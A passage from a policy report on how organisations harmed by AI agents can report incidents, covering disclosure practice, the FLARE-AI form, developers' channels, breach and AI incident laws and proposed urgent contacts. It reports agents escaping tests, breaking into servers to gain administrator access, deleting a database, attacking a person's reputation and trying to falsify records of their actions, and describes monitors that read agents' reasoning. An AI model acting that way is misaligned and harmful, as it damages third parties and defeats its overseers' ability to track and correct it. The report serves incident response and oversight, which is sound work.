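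Until then, both sides normally keep the flaw secret. CISA does not set a length for this embargo, and the two sides can negotiate it. It warns that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves, and that a leak becomes more likely as more people know. When the embargo ends, the company publishes an advisory and a CVE record, a public entry with a standard identifier, so that customers know what to update.

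A flaw in a shared component can affect dozens of vendors, and the researcher who finds it may not know them all. A coordinator can contact the vendors and help them agree on a publication date. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The international standard for disclosure is ISO/IEC 29147, and some laws now require companies to have a disclosure policy.

### Legal protection and payment

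A researcher who tests someone else's system may break anti-hacking laws even with good intentions. Many disclosure policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise to treat research that follows the policy as authorised and not to sue over it. CISA's sample wording adds that if a third party takes the researcher to court, the company will make its authorisation known. This is useful but does not give the researcher immunity, because one company cannot authorise testing of another company's systems.

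*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Safe-harbour terms appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but only 18% of the others. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), none of ten US state bills on advanced AI includes a safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help.

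Most victims of an AI agent don't need a safe harbour, because they can report the harm from their own logs. It would matter to a victim who followed the agent back into the operator's server to find out who was running it. But a safe harbour from the model's developer would not cover that access, because the server belongs to someone else.

Some companies also pay for reports through "bug bounties". About 40% of the AI companies in Piao and colleagues' sample did so, and 16% had a policy for receiving reports but did not pay for them. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address, and the remaining 36% had no public channel.

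Payment gives researchers a reason to look for software flaws they would otherwise ignore, but a shop owner whose website has crashed already has a reason to complain. Paying for reports of live harm might even tempt people to lure agents into harming them. Still, a bystander such as the student who caught the UK institute's agent arguably deserves a reward.

### When the agent is still running

OpenAI used ordinary disclosure in July 2026, when it told JFrog about the weakness in the package store that OpenAI's agents had been exploiting. This was the right thing to do for JFrog's other customers, but stopping the agents was a separate job that only OpenAI could do, and two days later they were on the internet again.

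The normal timetable would also have been too slow for Hugging Face. If the company had spotted the agents on Saturday, July 11, recognised them as OpenAI's and written to OpenAI at once, a reply within three business days could have arrived as late as Wednesday, long after the agents had gained administrator access.

| Part of the practice | For a software flaw | For an agent causing harm now |
|---|---|---|
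| Published contact | Leads to the product's maker | Helps only if the victim knows whose agent it is |
| Reply within days | Usually soon enough | Too slow, so someone must be on call |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | Let staff confirm the flaw | Times, addresses and samples are more useful |
| Repair | Ends the problem | Can wait until someone has stopped the agent |
| Secrecy until the repair | Keeps attackers from using the flaw | Can leave other victims without a warning |
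| Coordinator | Reaches every affected vendor | Could help find the right vendor |

Foudil and Shafranovich intend security.txt for flaw reports and advise against relying on it during an incident, because an intruder who controls a website can replace the contact address and receive the warnings. This risk is serious when a developer's agent has broken into a company and the developer wants to warn that company. The developer should confirm the address some other way, perhaps by telephone. The risk is minor for a victim writing to a developer, whose own website is presumably intact.

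Secrecy is less useful during a live incident. If a shop announces that an agent is flooding it with requests from certain addresses, other shops can check their logs, and an attacker learns very little. OpenAI also first learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public announcement. But a report may also reveal how an agent got in, and that part should stay private until the weakness is fixed.

Disclosure policies are written for people with technical skills that victims often lack. A researcher has usually tested the product deliberately and can demonstrate the flaw, whereas a shop owner may know only that the checkout stopped working at seven in the morning. A form that requires a proof of concept will deter such people. CISA advises companies to keep flaw reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook them. A victim is neither a researcher nor a customer, so it isn't clear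 whether the complaint should go with the flaw reports or to customer support.

The model may also have no flaw. The toy retailer's agent, for example, had no instructions for a missing price. A developer that treated the shop's complaint as a flaw report could reasonably answer that the model had worked as designed and close the case. Seven of the companies in Piao and colleagues' study exclude some AI problems because they result from expected behaviour. But the shop wants the developer to contact or suspend a customer, which the developer can do whether or not its model has a flaw.

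The same difficulty arises when a harm has no technical fix. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, follows traditional disclosure most closely for security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible and having a specific, feasible technical fix. The attack on Scott Shambaugh's reputation probably wouldn't meet that definition, because no software update would have removed the agent's blog post, although the agent's operator could have quickly taken it down.

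### Adapting disclosure to AI

Longpre told Stanford HAI, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), that people who found flaws in AI systems either emailed the developer and heard nothing more, or shamed the company on social media. Public complaints got Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane quick answers from chief executives, but a shop owner without an audience could easily get no answer.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a 34-author proposal for a more orderly reporting process. Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. For bad outputs, the report would also estimate how often they occur, since a model may produce them in only one attempt out of fifty. Developers would offer researchers a safe harbour and pay for reports of safety problems as well as security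 ones.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models too, so the center would pass each report to all the developers, hosting services and app makers concerned. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute explains that people who find flaws often report them to a single vendor and don't check whether others share the problem. The center would also decide how long a sensitive flaw should stay private.

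FLARE-AI, which several of the same people released on July 1, 2026, puts the standard report and the routing into practice. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing channels, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts. They found five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed or which one to use.
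- The channels accept different kinds of problem and classify them in incompatible ways.
- The forms range from 7 fields to 53, yet most omit details that developers need, such as whether someone reached the model through its website or through another company's product.
- Developers seldom pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- Few channels explain what to do about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence.

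In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: has harm already occurred, could someone exploit the flaw maliciously, and does the case involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

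The result is a file that both people and software can read. FLARE-AI does not store it by default. The reporter can download it and choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and incident databases. The system preselects likely recipients, such as the developer of a model named in the report.

FLARE-AI could suit a victim who doesn't know whose agent is responsible, because one report can go to several developers. The shop's hosting company had to ask three vendors to search for its planted code, and with FLARE-AI it could in principle send one report to all three. The form accepts "unknown" as the name of the system, but the automatic selection of developers then works much less well because it relies on knowing the model. The victim would have to guess which developers to tick.

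FLARE-AI's opening questions cover whether harm has occurred but not whether it is still occurring. Longpre and colleagues also compared the 12 existing channels on 29 kinds of information, from the reporter's name to the industry affected, but whether the harm was ongoing was not one of them. Adding that one question could let recipients handle ongoing incidents first, though it would achieve little unless someone also monitored incoming reports at weekends.

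There is little evidence yet about how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They ran into confusing terms and a missing "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both. Nobody has measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Until more join, a victim who urgently needs an agent stopped will have to contact the developer directly.

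### What the large developers offer

Longpre and colleagues looked at the developers' own forms between July 2025 and January 2026. The table shows the four they compared.

| Channel | What it covers | Required fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
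| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run reporting programmes for others. None of these channels fits a stranger whose systems an agent is attacking. OpenAI's content form comes closest because it covers incidents, but OpenAI offers it to users and developers for reporting content that breaks its rules. Someone with only server logs has no such content to show. The three vulnerability forms would suit a researcher who had worked out how to make an agent misbehave.

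The policies behind the forms differ in which reports they accept. Anthropic invites reports about the safety of its models as well as their security, although Longpre and colleagues note that its paid programme for model safety was open only to invited researchers. Google sends some problems to a separate programme for abuse, because it considers such risks part of how its products work. It generally rejects reports of jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards), partly on the ground that they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning doesn't hold for an agent, which can use the same session to break into somebody else's server.

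Meta also accepts reports about its AI products, and Piao and colleagues place it among the nine companies that most actively support such reporting. Meta's policy excludes some problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently. An affected party can seldom reproduce a problem, because an agent may behave differently when given the same task again.

Hugging Face, another of the nine, publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and hosts many more from other makers. It invites reports of threats that its policy does not list. But once somebody has downloaded a model, neither its maker nor Hugging Face can switch off that copy. A complaint about an agent built on such a model has to go to the agent's operator or to the company that rents out the machine it runs on.

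These policies and forms mostly predate the incidents of summer 2026, and developers may have improved them since. Large developers were already ahead of the rest of the industry. Only 8% of the companies that make models had no channel, compared with 36% of the whole sample. But a victim may well need to reach a company that doesn't make models, such as the software vendor that sold the toy retailer its price-checking agent.

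Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries from the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies mainly covered technical weaknesses. The policies mentioned harmful or insecure output 22 times and excluded it in 12 of those cases. They mentioned jailbreaks 11 times and excluded them in 8. Companies are much more willing to hear about leaks of their customers' data or theft of their own models than about harm their models do to other people.

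### False, duplicate and machine-written reports

A channel that anyone can use will attract reports that are wrong. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private schemes usually admit only researchers the company has invited. This filter is sensible for flaw reports, but applying it to incident reports would shut out almost every victim, because hardly anyone whose database an agent has just deleted will have a record of good reports.

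Genuine reports are increasing too. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports a count by Epoch AI, a research group, which found that 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The rise began in April, around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding such flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI expects more of them and has published a five-stage plan for handling them, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

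Report volume matters so much for live incidents because a backlog delays the response. Suppose a developer receives 500 reports a week, of which five are genuine, and each takes 20 minutes to assess. That is about 167 hours of work, or four full-time employees. If machine-written reports raise the total to 1,500 a week and the staff stays the same, 1,000 reports will be left over after the first week. A victim who writes in then will wait two weeks for someone to read the message. That wait is tolerable for most software flaws, but an agent could attack hundreds of other websites in that time.

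Sending reports to many recipients at once can increase the load. If someone uses a system like FLARE-AI to send a mistaken report to 20 developers, 20 teams have to assess it. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI also worried about floods of reports that differ only slightly in wording, and suggested using software to compare the reports' meaning.

Duplicate reports are more useful in a live incident than in ordinary disclosure. The tenth report of a known software flaw adds little, but complaints from ten shops about the same agent show that it is still running and how far the harm has spread. Staff should group these reports and move the group up the queue.

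Refusing everything written by a machine would also be a mistake. Hugging Face used an AI model to read its attack logs, and a shop owner with no technical training might sensibly use a chatbot to turn server records into a clear complaint. Piao and colleagues found two companies whose policies address researchers' use of AI, including a rule that researchers must disclose when they used it to write a report. Requiring disclosure is less strict than a ban, though neither will stop someone who is willing to lie.

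Developers can check some incident reports more easily than flaw reports. An expert may have to spend hours trying to reproduce a claimed flaw. But if an incident report includes a planted code like the small shop's, software can do most of the checking, provided the vendor has kept its logs.

The check also protects operators from false accusations. A retailer might report a competitor's lawful agent to get it suspended the day before a big sale. A mistaken flaw report mostly wastes the recipient's time, but a mistaken suspension can stop somebody's business. A developer that suspends an agent within hours must therefore be able to reverse the decision just as fast.

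## Who must be told of an incident by law?

Companies can largely decide how to handle reports of software flaws, but after an incident the law may specify who must be told and how soon. Breach notification laws apply when somebody gets into data or systems without permission, whatever tool they used. A newer and much smaller group of laws covers incidents caused by AI. Both kinds mostly require reports to regulators, and neither clearly requires a developer to notify a third party whose systems its agent broke into.

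### Personal data in the EU

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives different duties to controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For example, a shop is the controller of its customer list, and the company that hosts the list is usually a processor.

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) also count accidental deletion and attacks that make data temporarily unavailable as breaches. If PocketOS and its customers had been in the EU, the deletion of their bookings would have been a breach.

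The toy retailer's agent might also have caused a personal data breach when it flooded the small shop's website, if the shop's staff could no longer open customer records. But the shop would probably only have had to record the breach in its own files. The guidelines compare a hospital that loses access to medical data, which could put lives at risk, with a media company that cannot send its newsletter for several hours, which is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

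A controller must report a breach to its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The report is due without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of the controller becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people whose data are involved, as soon as it reasonably can. It can send the regulator an incomplete report and add details later, but it must explain the delay if the report is late. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

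Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A report from an outsider can therefore start the 72-hour notification period. In one example, someone receives a customer's data by mistake and sends the controller proof, which makes the controller aware at once. After a vaguer warning, such as a customer's report of a suspicious email, the controller has a short period to investigate before it is considered aware. If a developer sends a company transcripts in which an agent copies the company's customer database, the 72 hours probably begin when the message arrives.

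The time the developer took to write to the company does not count toward the reporting deadline. A company that heard in August about a break-in in January would still have three days to report it. But it could have violated the GDPR's separate requirement to have security measures good enough to detect breaches promptly.

Under the GDPR, a processor that discovers a data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The law sets no deadline in hours, and the processor doesn't have to assess the risk first. This duty covers some harm done by AI agents. If a bank's agent runs on a developer's service and the developer handles the bank's customer data under contract, the developer must tell the bank when those data leak. The duty doesn't require the developer to tell a company it has never dealt with.

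The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules by extending the deadline for telling regulators from 72 to 96 hours and concentrating on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The package is also meant to simplify overlapping duties to report one incident under several laws. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that national governments agreed their position in October 2026 and want a reporting portal in each country instead of the single European one the Commission proposed. The Parliament had not yet settled its position at that point, so the deadline remains 72 hours.

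### American breach laws and the security of essential services

The United States has no general federal breach law, but every state has its own. Most resemble section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code, which requires a business that owns or licenses personal information to tell affected California residents about a breach. Since January 2026, the deadline has been 30 days after the business discovers the breach or is notified of it. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also send a copy of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of telling the residents. A business that keeps the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately.

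State laws cover less information than the GDPR. California's law covers a name only when it appears with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number or medical details. It also covers an email address with its password. An agent that copied only names and furniture orders would trigger the GDPR but probably not California's law.

California's law also refers to data that "an unauthorized person" has acquired. A company would have a weak argument for not notifying anyone on the grounds that an AI agent is not a person, because the copied records end up with the organisation running the agent.

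A US federal rule issued under HIPAA requires healthcare providers and insurers to tell patients about a breach of their health data without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering it. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known by exercising "reasonable diligence", roughly the care expected of a prudent business in the same position. A hospital that ignored its own security alerts for a month could lose half of its 60 days before anybody there understood what had happened. The GDPR's deadline depends much more on what the organisation actually knew.

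The EU's NIS2 directive protects services rather than personal data. It applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health, banking and cloud computing. They must report any incident that causes or could cause severe disruption to their services, serious financial loss to themselves or considerable damage to others. They send the national cybersecurity authority or its response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. Organisations outside these sectors can report voluntarily.

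The American counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), does not yet bind private companies. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10 that the final rule was still under White House review, more than a year after its legal deadline. Only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The final rule's text was not public in October, when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so it was uncertain which companies and incidents the rule would cover. The Act itself sets the main reporting deadlines.

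| Law | What counts | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Loss, alteration or exposure of personal data | Controller | Regulator, and the people concerned if the risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware for the regulator; without undue delay for the people |
| GDPR | The same | Processor | Controller | Without undue delay |
| California's breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of sensitive personal data | Owner or licensee of the data | Residents, and the attorney general if over 500 | 30 days for residents, then 15 for the attorney general |
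| HIPAA's breach rule | Exposure of unsecured health data | Healthcare provider or insurer | Patients and the federal health department | At most 60 days after discovery for patients |
| NIS2 | Serious incident affecting a listed service | The organisation providing the service | National authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month |
| CIRCIA, once the rule is final | Serious cyber incident or ransom payment | Critical infrastructure company | CISA | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying |

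For smaller health breaches, affecting fewer than 500 people, the federal department can wait for a yearly report.

### Does the developer owe the victim notice?

All these duties fall on the organisation whose data or services were harmed, or on a contractor looking after them, and none falls on whoever caused the incident. A driver who hits a parked car usually has to leave a name and phone number, but breach laws have no comparable rule. Their drafters presumably had criminals in mind, and a legal duty would not make criminals notify their victims. The developer of an AI agent that breaks into a system is easier to regulate than a criminal because it has a known address, did not intend the break-in, and may have better records than the victim.

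Under the GDPR, the controller has the duty to report a breach. The developer of an agent that escaped from a test and took a victim's customer data was not the controller at the time, because it had no say in how the victim used the data. It therefore had no duty to report, even though the GDPR's definition of a breach doesn't specify whose security has to fail and the developer had arguably suffered a security failure of its own.

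The position is less clear once copies of the records are in the developer's logs. Storing personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, and a developer that finds the records and decides to keep them for its investigation is deciding how to use them, which seems to make it a controller. Article 14 generally gives a controller at most a month to inform people whose data it got from another source. There is an exception where informing them would take disproportionate effort, and a developer that had only a list of email addresses would probably rely on it. Even if Article 14 applied, the developer would have to inform the customers, not the company it had hacked.

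California's duty to alert the data's owner doesn't cover this case either, because it applies to a breach of data that a business itself maintains. When the agent breaks in, the victim maintains the data, not the developer. The developer would owe a notice only if somebody later stole copies of the data from its logs.

American courts also recognise a general principle that someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, which can include giving a warning. This duty could matter if an agent tampered with a hospital's drug records. It is much less likely to help a shop whose customer list was copied, since that harm is financial.

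A developer may still have good reasons to tell the victim, such as limiting the damage and its own liability, and a contract could also require it. OpenAI and Anthropic both contacted organisations whose systems their agents had entered in 2026. But under the breach laws alone, a victim would struggle to show that a developer broke the law by keeping quiet.

### The EU's AI Act

AI law starts from the other side and gives duties to those who make or run the system. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of these:

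- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Whether anyone must report an incident depends on the type of AI. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some policing. The company that puts such a system on the market, called the provider, must tell the national regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident happened. The provider should report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no more than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider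 may send an incomplete report first.

Under Article 26, the operator must report an incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the regulator. If the operator can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty.

Few of the agents described so far would fall under these two articles. The high-risk list does not include price-checking agents or ordinary coding agents like the one at PocketOS. The European Commission originally announced that the incident rules would apply from August 2026, but an amendment passed that July postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the amendment in the text of the Act. The reporting article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it has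 little to apply to until the law classifies systems as high-risk.

Article 55 matters more for the incidents of 2026. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible fixes to the Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it with fines until August 2026.

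It is disputed whether Article 55 covers an agent that escapes from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which would exempt an unreleased model. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but it uses that phrase for planned trials, not for an agent that reaches the internet by accident. However, under the Act's introductory recitals, a developer should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the articles.

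OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, in *Lawfare*) argues that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful that even this intrusion was reportable, but Hennis writes for a training company, and the *Lawfare* legal analysis deserves more weight. The intrusion involved both a model that OpenAI now sells and one that it never planned to release. It would be easier to argue that the Act doesn't cover an incident caused only by an unreleased model.

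A break-in also has to fit the definition of a serious incident. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so copying thousands of people's records could qualify under the third heading. Damage to property is harder to show. According to Taylor Wessing, the factors in the Commission's draft guidance include how important the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. An agent that deletes a database that has no backup would fit these factors much better than one that only copies it.

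The Commission may settle some of this. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked the companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what they changed in response. If the Commission had to ask how many incidents there were, the reports it already had were probably incomplete.

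### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The 5-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks, which the Act's definition doesn't mention. This suggests that the Code's drafters thought a serious attack by a model should be reportable, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act. After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report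 within 60 days of resolving it.

Attribution matters legally because the reporting deadline runs from when a developer links the incident to its model. OpenAI knew about Hugging Face's intrusion from July 16 but linked it to its own agents only on July 20, so under the Code it would have had until July 25 to report. A developer that is slow to investigate a complaint therefore gets more time to report, unless a regulator decides that it should have known sooner.

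The Code is also the clearest of these instruments on the role of outsiders. To find serious incidents, developers are supposed to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They should also tell users, businesses that build on their models, and "other third parties" which channels they can use to report to the developer or the authorities. These third parties clearly include a shop whose website an agent has crashed.

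But the Code doesn't require an emergency contact or a reply within a certain time, and it doesn't give the shop a right to an investigation. A developer could argue that a web form for users' complaints is enough. Mengesha and colleagues similarly criticise the Code's wider monitoring duties for calling for many kinds of data without setting a method for analysing them. Incident reports go to the AI Office, and the Code doesn't require the developer to send the victim a copy.

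Article 85 of the Act also lets any person or organisation, including a victim, complain directly to a market surveillance authority if they have reason to think a company broke the Act. A shop owner who has only a slow website and a list of unfamiliar network addresses to go on may have no such reason.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing power. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

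The definition is narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

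The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so only that last category could have applied. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. People could disagree about whether small-scale tampering shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law sets no standard for deciding.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a channel through which both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. No other law discussed here has an official channel specifically for the public to report AI incidents, so this is an advance, but it would be of little use to most victims. The theft of a shop's customer list, for example, would fall far short of the threshold for a critical safety incident. A report must also include whether the incident involved the developer's internal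 use of a model, which the victim usually cannot know. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and it has no duty to pass the public's reports to the developer, which is the party that could stop the agent.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. From January 2027, large developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as covering only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers, with no requirement to publish the reports. They found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU and these two states as of May 2026. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems and reports about general-purpose models go to different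 bodies, and no one is responsible for combining them.

| Rule | What counts | Who tells whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Operator tells the provider, then the regulator | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The same | Provider tells the national regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, the same dates |
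| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Developer tells the AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | The same, with cyberattacks listed | Signatory tells the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if lives are at risk | January 2026 |
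| RAISE Act | Much as in California | Large developer tells the new state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### One break-in under each law

In this hypothetical case, an American developer that has signed the Code of Practice is testing a model it already sells in the EU. On Monday, November 2, 2026, the model, running as an agent, gets out of its test environment and copies the customer records of a furniture shop in Lyon. The shop has 40,000 customers, 600 of them in California, and the records include email addresses and unencrypted passwords. The developer finds the records in its logs on November 16 and recognises what happened. On Wednesday, November 18, it sends the shop proof.

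| Law | Who must tell whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The shop tells the French data protection authority | November 21 |
| GDPR | The shop tells its customers, because stolen passwords are a high risk | Without undue delay |
| California's breach law | The shop tells its 600 Californian customers | December 18 |
| California's breach law | The shop tells the state's attorney general | 15 days after telling those customers |
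| HIPAA, NIS2 and CIRCIA | Nobody, since a furniture shop is outside all three | – |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | Nobody, since the agent is not a high-risk system | – |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | The developer tells the AI Office, if this is a serious incident | November 21 |
| SB 53 | Probably nobody, since the agent hurt no one and did not deceive its developer | – |
| RAISE Act | Nobody before 2027, and probably nobody after | – |

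The shop has most of the definite duties, although its only part in the incident was being hacked. Those duties all depend on the message of November 18, which no law in the table clearly required. If the developer had reported only to the AI Office, it might have met its own obligations while the shop knew nothing and 40,000 people went on using stolen passwords. The AI Office could tell the shop or urge the developer to do so, but the Act sets no deadline for either.

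Other victims would have different deadlines. An American clinic that first heard of the break-in on November 18 would normally have 60 days, until January 17, to tell its patients. But if a reasonably diligent clinic would have spotted the intruder on the first day, the 60 days would end on January 1. A large German hospital covered by NIS2 would have to send an early warning by November 19 if the incident was serious enough, and would also have to comply with the GDPR. An American power company would have no federal deadline under CIRCIA until the rule takes effect.

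If the developer had never put the model on the market, it could rely on the Act's exclusion for testing and might not have to tell the AI Office anything. The shop's duties would stay the same, because breach laws apply in the same way whether the intruder was a commercial product, a test model or a person.

An outside evaluator may have been running the test and noticed the break-in first. Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on the developer, so the evaluator would not have to report under any of them. It might have to tell the developer, depending on their contract. Until the evaluator told the developer, the developer might not know that its model was involved, and the Code's five-day reporting period would not have started.

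The developer also has to decide what to do with the 40,000 records in its logs. Deleting them at once would protect the customers, but the shop may need them to establish exactly what the agent took. Keeping them makes it harder for the developer to deny that it is a controller with its own GDPR duties. The safest course is probably to tell the shop about the copies in the first message, restrict access to them, ask the shop what it needs and delete the rest.

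## What reporting channels between developers and affected organisations have been proposed?

The furniture shop in Lyon learned of the break-in only because the developer chose to write to it. Several groups want to make such warnings routine, and most of their proposals followed the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Victims also need a way to reach whoever can stop the agent. A confidential database can help the industry avoid future incidents without helping a shop whose website is down now.

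| Channel | Who sends the report | Who receives it | Who can then stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent contact | Anyone an agent is harming | Staff on call at a developer | The developer |
| Outbound notice | The developer, operator or evaluator | The affected party | The sender, who may already have done so |
| Clearing house | Its members, or anyone | Many companies at once | Whichever company finds a match |
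| Government intake | Mostly developers | A public agency | The developer, if the agency passes the report on |
| Agent-filed report | An agent that saw the harm | Any of the above | Depends on who receives it |

### An urgent contact at each developer

A victim who suspects a particular developer's model needs to be able to reach someone at that developer at any hour. The proposals made since July mostly cover what companies should disclose, with little on who should take victims' calls.

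In May, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pointed out that an institution can have a way to receive reports without being able to act on them (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). It recommends that institutions have designated staff, clear procedures and enough capacity for the incidents they expect. The Forum is mainly discussing authorities that receive formal reports, but developers that receive reports directly can have the same problem.

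OpenAI's new incident plan contains much of what an urgent contact would need. The monitors that read its agents' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page somebody day or night. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. But the plan starts from an automated alert or an employee's observation and has no equivalent for outside complaints. If a victim's report could page staff in the same way, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a test would cover those complaints too.

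Anyone could use such a contact. The first message would need only the times, network addresses, a few log lines and whether the activity is continuing. To check that the reporter speaks for the business under attack, the developer's staff could call the business on its published telephone number, since an intruder may control its email. They should also look for the reported requests in their own records, because an impostor would find it hard to guess what those contain.

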